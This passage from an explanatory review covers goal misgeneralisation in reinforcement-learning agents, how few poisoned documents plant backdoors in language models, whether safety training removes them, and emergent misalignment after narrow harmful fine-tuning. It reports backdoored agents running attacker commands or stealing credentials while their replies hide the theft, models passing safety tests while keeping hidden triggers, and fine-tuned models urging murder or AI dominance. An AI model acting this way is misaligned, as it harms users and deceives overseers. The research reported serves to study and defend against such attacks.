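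He added that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile would still be dangerous, because once it was powerful enough it could force people's faces into smiles. In that case the developers would have taught exactly the target they chose, but the target would have been a bad one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification. In goal misgeneralisation, the training signal is right but the system learns a different goal. Both can happen in the same system.

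*Magical Categories* also tells what may be the best-known story about training data. The US Army trains a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network classifies another 100 photographs correctly, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

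Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, and it probably isn't. The writer Gwern Branwen collected dozens of contradictory versions for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In a 1992 version by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks stand in sunshine, while the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Branwen traces the legend to a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s.

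In 1962 and 1963, Philco-Ford ran a real project to find tanks in aerial photographs. One of its researchers later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. The team's preliminary studies already included a step that removed overall brightness, the cue that many versions of the story rely on. Yudkowsky's point doesn't depend on the tank story, because Sagawa and colleagues showed the same failure under controlled conditions in their waterbirds experiments.

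### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues looked for the same failure in a system that acts, rather than one that only labels photographs of birds. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. Here, the curator's examples are the situations in which the program practises.

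CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. The standard training run used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The rewards were correct throughout, since the agent scored if and only if it reached the coin.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it still had some effect on their behaviour.

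The researchers also tried moving the coin in some of the training levels. Moving it in 2% of them, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. Small changes to the training levels don't always work so well. An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze also learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

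The researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the CoinRun agents had learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. The agents that reached it ran straight through in all 114 cases. But the training method also uses a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Training on the same levels had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in the agents' behaviour and reaching the wall in the critic's estimates.

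In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers later offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Most people shown Cotra's thneebs would have gone by shape and chosen the line. In another game the agent earned points only by opening chests with keys. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, because it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

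Shah and colleagues found that a wrong goal can be worse than no goal. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could see its own score. Moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck.

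*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system with a better model of the world may plan more competently towards the wrong goal. It repeats a conjecture that this happened with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave competent answers to questions about committing crimes. InstructGPT may have learned to be informative, when its developers wanted it to be helpful and harmless.

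Better-chosen levels do help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that selects levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below what it could have scored. If the coin is out of place in one level in 1,000, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct this. But the agent loses all the reward on that one level, so a method that selects the worst levels will keep training the agent on it. The paper proves that training which fully minimises the worst expected regret rules out this kind of failure. Current methods don't always achieve this, but they were more robust than ordinary random variation.

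### Simple rules and rewarded behaviour

The number of concepts that fit a training set is a poor guide to which one a network will learn. The writer Zack Davis made this objection in arguments over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everybody. They suggest that an AI's preferences could be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results.

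Davis replied that deep networks strongly favour simple functions. Many parameter settings compute nearly the same function, and the simple functions take up large regions of the space that training searches. If the 5 labelled images in the three-pixel example all fit the rule "yes if the left pixel is black", a learner with this bias will nearly always choose that rule over the other 7 concepts that fit them.

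He also pointed to experiments. In 2018 Draxler and colleagues showed that one can usually find a path between the parameters of two trained networks along which performance stays good. In 2022 Moschella and colleagues joined parts of separately trained networks without retraining them, which would be hard to explain if the networks had learned unrelated solutions.

CoinRun fits this picture. The failure was consistent across training runs that began from different random parameters. As Yudkowsky's argument implies, the levels alone didn't determine the goal, but together with the learner they quite reliably produced one that the curator hadn't meant.

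Defenders of the book made much the same point. A bias towards simple rules doesn't make the simplest rule a safe one, and a rule that is simple for a network may look very strange to people. Davis agreed that nobody knows which data would give an AI the full range of human values, but he disputed that the outcome is unpredictable in principle. If it follows regular laws, researchers can study those laws before the stakes become high.

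Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, made a related case in 2023 in response to a warning from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution shaped people to want honey and freshly killed gazelle, but they ended up wanting ice cream, which didn't exist at the time. Pope found this unsurprising, because eating ice cream activates the brain's reward circuits, which makes the person more likely to eat it again. He argued that evolution produced those circuits but couldn't control what people would later eat, whereas an AI developer can choose both the experiences and the rewards. He advised developers not to reward AIs for bad actions.

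One critic answered that developers lose this control once a system leaves its curated data and learns from new experiences. CoinRun is also a difficulty for Pope's argument, because no agent ever earned a point for running past a coin. Pope allows for such cases by listing misleading correlations in the data as a separate cause of bad behaviour. He claims only that ice cream isn't an example of this.

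Neural networks can evidently learn more from examples than Yudkowsky expected in 2008, when he mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2016 a network from the Go program AlphaGo, trained on expert games and then on games against itself, won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source Go program without looking ahead. The full AlphaGo, however, also relied on search.

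Davis himself warns in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) that a learned judgement of which actions are good may be right in practically every ordinary case and still be unsafe. If a powerful system searches through huge numbers of unusual actions for the one that scores highest, it may find one that the judgement gets badly wrong. Image classifiers have this weakness, since tiny changes that people don't notice can make them call a bird a bicycle.

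Researchers have reduced the weakness by training classifiers on such altered images. Gaziv and colleagues found that the alterations needed to fool the improved classifiers also changed what people saw in pictures shown for up to 0.8 seconds. The alterations measured 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of the same size had no effect on people. Davis takes this as a clue, though not proof, that learned concepts can match human ones closely.

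### The villain's aim

If Yudkowsky is right that examples leave the goal open, malicious people have no better way of communicating a concept to a system than Hibbard had. Suppose someone wants an agent that seeks out traps, so they put a trap at the right-hand end of every level and reward the agent for reaching it. The agent would probably learn to run to the right. If somebody then moved the trap, the agent would probably run past it, as the other agents ran past the coin.

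A vandal who will settle for any damage, however, may not always need to teach a system a specific goal, because there are many ways for a system to do harm and few for it to do what people want. Langosco and colleagues used only correct rewards to train an agent that was bad at collecting coins, and a vandal could have done the same without knowing what the agent would pursue instead. But a thief who wants the system to move money into one particular account, and to do nothing suspicious before then, has to teach it a goal as specific as any well-meaning curator's.

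Even the vandal will often end up with a useless system instead of a harmful one. The agent that followed the anti-expert did much worse than chance because it was still good at following and someone had paired it with a partner that led it wrong. When its view was upside down, the agent was harmless. Data that damages a system's skills along with its goals will tend to produce the same harmless failure. The vandal also has to get the system past its developer's tests, so the system must behave well in the situations the developer thinks of and badly elsewhere, which takes more precision than simply doing damage.

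The argument that harm is the easier target counts possibilities, so it shares the weakness Davis found in the book. In an invented example, ten rules fit a training set. One does what people want, three do damage and six achieve nothing. The vandal has a 30% chance only if the learner picks a rule at random. If the learner nearly always picks the simplest rule, the vandal needs that rule to be harmful, and counting the harmful rules doesn't show whether it is.

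If Davis and Pope are right, a villain who understands how the learner works can choose examples that steer it toward a particular goal. Pope argues that how easily developers can instil a tendency depends roughly on how much data demonstrates it. Human writing contains a great deal of fraud, cruelty and revenge, but hardly anyone whose whole purpose is to copy a strawberry cell by cell, Yudkowsky's example of a precisely specified task. On this view, a villain should find it fairly easy to teach ordinary human wickedness and hard to teach a peculiar private goal. The thief's goal would be somewhere in between, since text often describes theft but rarely mentions that bank account. The later experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples made language models behave badly in general, are directly relevant to this prediction.

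If training data determines behaviour predictably, an inspector who knows how a system generalises can work out what a suspicious training set would teach it, just as a malicious curator can. If generalisation is erratic, the curator can't reliably produce the behaviour they want, but the inspector can't predict what the data will teach either. A curator's bad intentions would therefore matter most when the curator understands how the system learns and the inspector doesn't.

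### A million good curators

An online discussion from 2023, *Are extrapolation-based AIs alignable?*, addressed the opposite question of whether any dataset could produce a language model that does good even when bad people use it. The opening post concluded that this was unlikely, because if there is any situation in which the model should explain how to build a nuclear weapon, such as an approaching asteroid, a bad user can pretend to be in it.

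The participants then simplified the problem by assuming that the users are good and that a million good people volunteer to write and label the data. Nobody was sure what to tell the volunteers. They could leave out all examples of bad behaviour, but that would make the dataset much smaller and the model less capable. The model might also fail to recognise a fraud when somebody asked for help with one. If the volunteers kept these examples and labelled them, the model would learn how to do both good and bad things and which is which, but one participant observed that this knowledge is equally useful for doing either.

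Another participant suggested designing the dataset so that the simplest way to reproduce its labels is to imitate a good human being. But good people make mistakes, and they tend to make the same ones. Suppose the volunteers label a million statements as true or false and share misconceptions that make 2% of the labels wrong. A model that learns "what is true" needs corrections for those labels. By the description-length formula that Marty and colleagues used, the corrections take about 0.14 bits per label, or roughly 141,000 bits in all. The rule "what these people believe" needs no corrections. If it takes fewer than 141,000 more bits to write down than "what is true", it becomes the better fit, and the model learns to tell people what they already think. Ten million labels with the same misconceptions would raise that limit to 1.4 million bits, so more volunteers would make this problem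 worse.

The CoinRun agent would have learned nothing about coins from another 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, but it learned a good deal from 2,000 with the coin elsewhere. The volunteers should therefore look for situations in which being good and merely seeming good lead to different actions, and label those with particular care. They will still miss situations nobody has thought of yet, as the ancient Greeks would have missed life support.

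### Evidence that would separate the views

Repeating the same training from different random starting parameters is a basic test of whether goals are chaotic. The CoinRun runs gave consistent results, but CoinRun is a small game with few things to pursue. If large language models learned clearly different goals from the same data, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

Agreement between training runs would not prove Davis right, because ten runs could all produce the same running agent when the person who chose the data expected one that collects coins. A stricter test would ask people who know the data and the learner's design to write down in advance how the system will behave when conditions change. Their success rate would measure how well anyone, malicious or not, can choose data to produce the behaviour they intend.

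Researchers could test whether harm is easier to teach than benefit by choosing pairs of equally specific goals, one harmful and one harmless, and giving each the same number of examples. Other people would then test the systems in situations the curators hadn't seen. If the harmful goals took hold more often, malicious curators would have an advantage. Researchers could also include goals that hardly anybody has written about, to test Pope's claim that the supply of examples is what matters. Testing his advice about rewards would require a different experiment, in which researchers train a system on data where no bad action earns a reward and then look for bad behaviour.

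## How few bad documents can plant a hidden behaviour, 2023 to 2026

Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors is a share of the training set, and early researchers on language model poisoning mostly measured poisoned data as a share too. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of a large language model's pretraining data. If a backdoor needs a fixed share, the size of modern training sets gives some protection, because the attacker must supply more text. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters would then need 12 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to supply 12 million of them to reach 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attacker would have to supply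 260 million.

Fine-tuning experiments had already suggested that a small number of bad examples might be enough. In 2023 Alexander Wan and colleagues needed only about 100 to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. But researchers usually reported bad data as a share of the total and didn't vary the amount of clean data, so it was unclear whether the share or the number mattered.

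The flower recogniser gives a reason to expect that the number of bad documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. Genuine photographs of yellow roses provide evidence against false labels on yellow roses. But genuine photographs don't have blue dots, so even a million more of them would provide no evidence against the rule about the dot.

The description-length formula that Marty and colleagues used leads to the same conclusion. A backdoor is an extra rule that takes a fixed number of bits to describe. It saves bits on every bad document and makes no difference to the clean ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and saves 10 bits per bad document. After 200 bad documents, it has saved as many bits as it takes to describe, whether the training set has a million other documents or a billion. Real training follows this formula only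 roughly, so the argument needs testing on real models.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest pretraining experiment of this kind up to then. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 bad documents at random through each model's normal training text. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, but some of the models in the two smaller sizes got half or twice as much, to vary the amount of clean data without changing the model size. The team trained every combination three times.

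The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were no harder to poison. They also picked up the behaviour at a similar stage of training, after about the same number of bad documents.

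These documents made the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared, but it otherwise wrote normally. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. A reader can notice an increase of 50, and the successful attacks produced increases of over 200. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas willingness to help with crimes, for example, only becomes a useful measure after post-training has taught the model to refuse.

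Producing gibberish does much less harm than theft or sabotage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a website's owner might even plant this behaviour to stop chatbots from using the site's pages. It is also easy to learn, since the model only has to abandon its usual predictions and any nonsense will do. The results from the 72 models therefore don't show how many documents a more harmful backdoor would need.

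Souly and colleagues tried a more structured behaviour on Pythia, a series of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. They took a snapshot of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through pretraining and trained it to switch from English to German on a trigger. The share of bad examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many the model had seen. The model needed more bad examples when many were packed into the same training step, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

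Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests if the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate. Across the same range of training set sizes, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, needed between 50 and 90 bad examples to switch to German at least 80% of the time. An equation the researchers fitted to the GPT-3.5 results implies that this hundredfold increase raises the number needed by only about five, but they warn that other equations could fit about as well.

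These numbers can change with the training setup. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, reduced the number of bad examples GPT-3.5 needed from 90 to 20.

### What the clean examples do

The number also depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden behaviour in an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. When the trigger appeared, the agent did what the user had asked but also sent the user's login credentials to the attacker. In the main test, its replies never mentioned the theft, while an unmodified model with the same action in its record mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

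The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different numbers of bad and clean examples. They counted the backdoor as planted if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 bad examples reached that level, even when bad examples made up nearly half of the training set. Success became common at about 1,000 bad examples and above. Near the threshold, success depended partly on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of bad and clean examples finished with almost the same training error, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

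Clean examples did make one difference: they made poisoned models less likely to steal credentials without the trigger. When the bad examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models stole credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When bad examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stole that rarely. This difference helps the attacker, because an agent that also steals without the trigger is much easier to catch.

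Clean examples can be what makes an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of bad examples may fail to plant a backdoor alone, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They found this in both language models and an image classifier. A flower recogniser illustrates a possible reason. If someone fine-tunes it only on roses with a blue dot, all labelled "daisy", the data fits two rules: the dot means "daisy", or all roses are now called daisies. Adding ordinary roses labelled "rose" rules out the second. A developer who adds clean data to dilute suspicious data may therefore make matters worse.

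### Planting a harmful command in pretraining

Pallakonda and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the model and then publishes it. An outsider who publishes on the web is more likely to get text into the pretraining data than to train the model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text could plant a harmful action that would remain in the finished agent.

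Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it bad. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to issue a command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine.

The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, and the other was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. They ran the agent 32 times on each test request and checked whether it wrote the command. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after all the clean post-training.

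| Parameters | Ordinary text, single attempt | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The paper's main figure, 92.7%, is the share of requests for which the largest agent wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. In a single attempt, it did so about half the time. Hu and colleagues justify the higher figure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is the relevant one for somebody who makes one request.

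With the rare string, the risk also varied between requests. If every request had carried the same 1.8% risk on each attempt, about 44% of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

Without the trigger, the finished agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and agents trained without the bad documents never wrote it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability. But the attack depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the documents. The table shows the better of two designs, and with the other, the largest agent reached only 3.2% in 32 attempts for ordinary text and 0.0% for the rare string.

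The bad text made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents. That is roughly 240 times as much bad text as in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, which used 420,000 tokens in 250 documents.

Hu and colleagues also tried using fewer documents. With 250 documents, all five runs produced the command for 0.0% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single attempts. These documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount of text that had reliably planted gibberish. An attack with 50,000 documents did no better, at 0.8%, but each result came from a single training run, so the difference is probably chance.

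A harmful command may take far more data to plant than gibberish, but the results aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues measured success after full post-training, whereas the gibberish models had had none. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they also tried 2,500 documents only with the weaker of the two triggers.

The planted command was also always the same text, so these agents had learned a fixed response to a trigger, which is much less than a harmful disposition or a goal. It is still an open question whether a few documents could teach an agent to do harm that varies with the circumstances, such as hiding a different flaw in each program it writes.

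### Larger models and more data

The success rates in the table rise steeply with the size of the model. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had looked for the same effect in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were bad. One kind of bad example taught the model to comply with harmful requests, another to be hostile towards a particular politician, and a third to write insecure code when a trigger appeared.

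Larger models generally learned more of the harmful compliance and the political bias from the same data. The estimate for harmful compliance implies that a model ten times as large scores about 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The backdoor result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger models seemed to be less affected. Without Gemma-2, the trend was significant for all three kinds of bad example by the end of training, but excluding the one series that runs against a trend makes it easier to find one.

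*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) provides similar evidence on a small scale. In the one fine-tuning setup it describes, planting a reliable backdoor took about 23 bad examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

Larger models may be more vulnerable, but Souly and colleagues found no drop in the number of bad documents needed, probably because their larger models also had more clean text. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, as did the experiment in the table, so only the size of the model changed. A larger model may learn more from each bad document, while the additional clean text weakens the effect a little. These two influences would roughly cancel out, leaving the number needed about the same. Souly and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

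Their experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in how many documents models of different sizes need, because it tested only 100, 250 and 500. If the smallest model had needed 240 documents and the largest 110, both would still have failed at 100 and succeeded at 250. A gap that large is unlikely, because the models learned the behaviour at a similar pace, but a smaller one would be consistent with "near-constant".

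In either case, a larger training set gives less protection than it would if an attacker had to supply a fixed share of the data. An attacker who needs 250 documents still needs only 250 when the developer collects 20 times as much text, and has more places to put them. It is less certain how far this applies to today's leading models, which are far larger than any in these pretraining experiments. The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters for gibberish and 4 billion for the harmful command. Hu and colleagues expect the leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but confirming that would take much more computing power than they had.

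### Whether clean training removes the behaviour

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known experiment on whether later training on clean data can remove the effect of bad documents that a developer can't find. They trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave in response to a trigger, for example by writing code with security holes, and then gave the models standard safety training.

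*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises evidence that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, and the model then passed its safety tests while keeping the hidden behaviour. Backdoors were more persistent in larger models than in smaller ones.

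Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the behaviour after pretraining, in a separate round of fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only add documents to the web can't fine-tune the model. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows what a firmly planted backdoor can survive, but not whether an outsider could plant one that firmly.

Zhang and colleagues put bad documents into the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models clean post-training. A backdoor that made the models output gibberish survived even when bad text was only 0.001% of the pretraining data, or about a million tokens. At 0.1%, false beliefs also survived, such as one about which of two rivers is longer. The models gave these wrong answers without a trigger, so the behaviour was not hidden.

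A backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not persist. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, though they often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated response.

Other backdoors have faded with further training. In the Pythia model that switched to German, Souly and colleagues found that the success rate fell slowly during clean pretraining, and that the speed depended on how they had spread the bad examples. When they put all the bad examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Far fewer examples weakened the backdoor when they directly contradicted the behaviour. After about 100 examples of German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 switched to German on the trigger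 less than 30% of the time. The researchers used these examples as a stand-in for safety training and did not test realistic safety training.

Clean training may also make a weakening backdoor harder to find. The Pythia model at first responded to some strings that resembled its trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly corrected these false responses, but the model's response to the real trigger declined slowly.

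The harmful command hardly faded when the trigger was ordinary text. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, the success rate in 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning on good examples, 91.3% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 92.7% after practice on command-line tasks. Before any of this training, the average was only 30.2%. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model did not yet know the conversation format the agent would use. Fine-tuning on good examples taught it the format and so made the backdoor more effective.

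Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got the opposite result with a backdoor they planted during fine-tuning. Their models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Clean preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one, then reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero at every model size.

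The amount of bad data may explain part of the disagreement. Sanderson and colleagues used roughly 23 to 90 bad examples in these tests, and the GPT-3.5 models that Souly and colleagues retrained had been trained on 90 or 180. The surviving harmful command came from about 500,000 documents. But quantity can't explain all of the disagreement, because harmful compliance disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' models even though 0.1% of the pretraining data was bad.

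The content of the clean training probably matters too. Safety training contains many harmful requests and refusals, so it is directly relevant to a backdoor that makes a model comply with such requests, but not very relevant to one that makes it produce gibberish. But the agents with the harmful-command backdoor kept it despite training on tens of thousands of clean command-line examples. Nobody has yet separately varied the amount of bad data, the stage at which it is introduced and the kind of clean training in models of the same size.

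A backdoor may remain in a model even when its success rate is near zero. Sanderson and colleagues describe theirs as deactivated rather than eliminated, because a second batch of bad data could bring it back. In one version of preference training, a separate model learns from people's ratings and then scores the assistant's answers. Corrupting 5% of those ratings had almost no effect on a model that hadn't been trained on bad data before, but it revived the backdoor in models that had already seen bad examples in fine-tuning. Testing after either stage alone would have made the attack look negligible. When the researchers added a round of clean preference training between the two stages, the corrupted ratings no longer revived the backdoor.

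## How narrow harmful training changes a model's general behaviour, 2025 to 2026

A backdoor makes a model give one harmful response to one signal and leaves the rest of its behaviour mostly unchanged. In early 2025, researchers discovered by accident that bad training data can have a much broader effect. After they trained a language model to do one kind of work badly, it began to give harmful answers on subjects the training hadn't covered. They named this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what a system's developers and users want. Experiments on emergent misalignment come closest so far to showing that examples can teach a harmful disposition.

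### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole, without comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The code copies the file but also lets everybody with access to the computer change the copy.

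Afterwards the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, as the researchers expected. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user complained of boredom, the model suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired pills. It advised a user who was fed up with their husband to hire a killer. In other answers it praised Nazi ideology or wrote that AI should enslave humans.

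GPT-4o also scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Even so, four out of five answers from the fine-tuned GPT-4o were not misaligned, and the misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20% rate comes from eight questions the researchers selected. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

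In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, one referee pressed this point. On the 48 questions, every model except GPT-4o had given harmful answers around 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1, and added that the exact rate mattered less than the fact that the effect existed, since a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it rarely does so. The referee also asked whether the harmful answers came from a high temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. The researchers tried lower temperatures and the effect persisted, with no clear pattern.

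### What the controls rule out

The researchers trained other models on nearly the same data to find out what caused the change. One dataset paired the same kind of programming tasks with secure code. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so training on 6,000 short programming answers does not by itself cause the change.

The insecure-code models behaved differently from models that the researchers had fine-tuned specifically to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave harmful responses to innocent ones. This counts against another possible explanation, that the insecure-code training had simply broken the model's habit of refusing. A referee found that explanation so plausible that the whole result seemed unsurprising,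 because earlier research had traced refusals to a single pattern of activity inside language models, which a narrow dataset might switch off.

In the most informative control, the code was still insecure, but the user explicitly asked for it to be, for instance to teach a class on computer security. Training on this set did not produce similar misalignment, so the code itself can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. Somebody who supplies flawed code for a lesson is being helpful, unlike somebody who slips it to an unsuspecting stranger.

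The referee suggested a less human-like explanation, that the model may respond to the mention of teaching as a strong, friendly cue without inferring anything about intentions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It does suggest that sinister vocabulary is an unlikely cause, because the teaching set contains the same code. The researchers had also removed comments and suspicious variable names beforehand. The words "kill" and "exploit" never occur in the 6,000 examples, and "payload" occurs five times.

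The result of the teaching control has not been replicated in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the teaching versions 4.5 to 8.0%, so the order was, if anything, reversed. The first training step did push the model slightly further towards harmful answers when the code came without the teaching request. But the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both datasets, and ordinary friendly chat pushed harder in the same direction than insecure code did. A model of this size may be too weak to show the contrast. For now, most of the evidence about intention comes from the original experiment.

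Post-training teaches a model at length what good and bad assistants do, which might make it easy to turn a good assistant into a bad one. Betley and colleagues also ruled out this cause, by fine-tuning a base model, which had only been through pretraining. It answered every question with code, so they had to wrap their questions in a template for a web application. Inside the template, it gave harmful answers more often than the post-trained version did. The comparison is rough, because a line of code that makes a web page display "join my cult" is both insecure code and a sinister answer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found the effect in models without safety training, and after reinforcement learning.

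Finally, a trigger can conceal the harmful tendency. In one version of the experiment, the model became misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular signal. A malicious curator could therefore use a backdoor to hide emergent misalignment, so that the model misbehaves across many topics but only when the trigger is present.

### Bad advice about medicine, money and sport

A referee objected that these results might be peculiar to computer code, but other teams had answered the objection by the time the article appeared. Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. One answer was that a kayaker heading for white water doesn't strictly need a helmet and life jacket. According to the *Peer Review File*, up to 40% of the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, with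 coherence above 95%.

The coherence matters because fine-tuning can damage a model, which may then produce nasty nonsense. Training on insecure code had often made open models incoherent, and the 32-billion-parameter one in the Nature article gave coherent misaligned answers less than a tenth of the time. Training on bad advice produced more harmful answers in fluent prose. It also caused misalignment in models with as few as 500 million parameters. The rate of misaligned answers rose with model size except in Google's Gemma series, which had also been the exception in the poisoning experiments of Bowen and colleagues.

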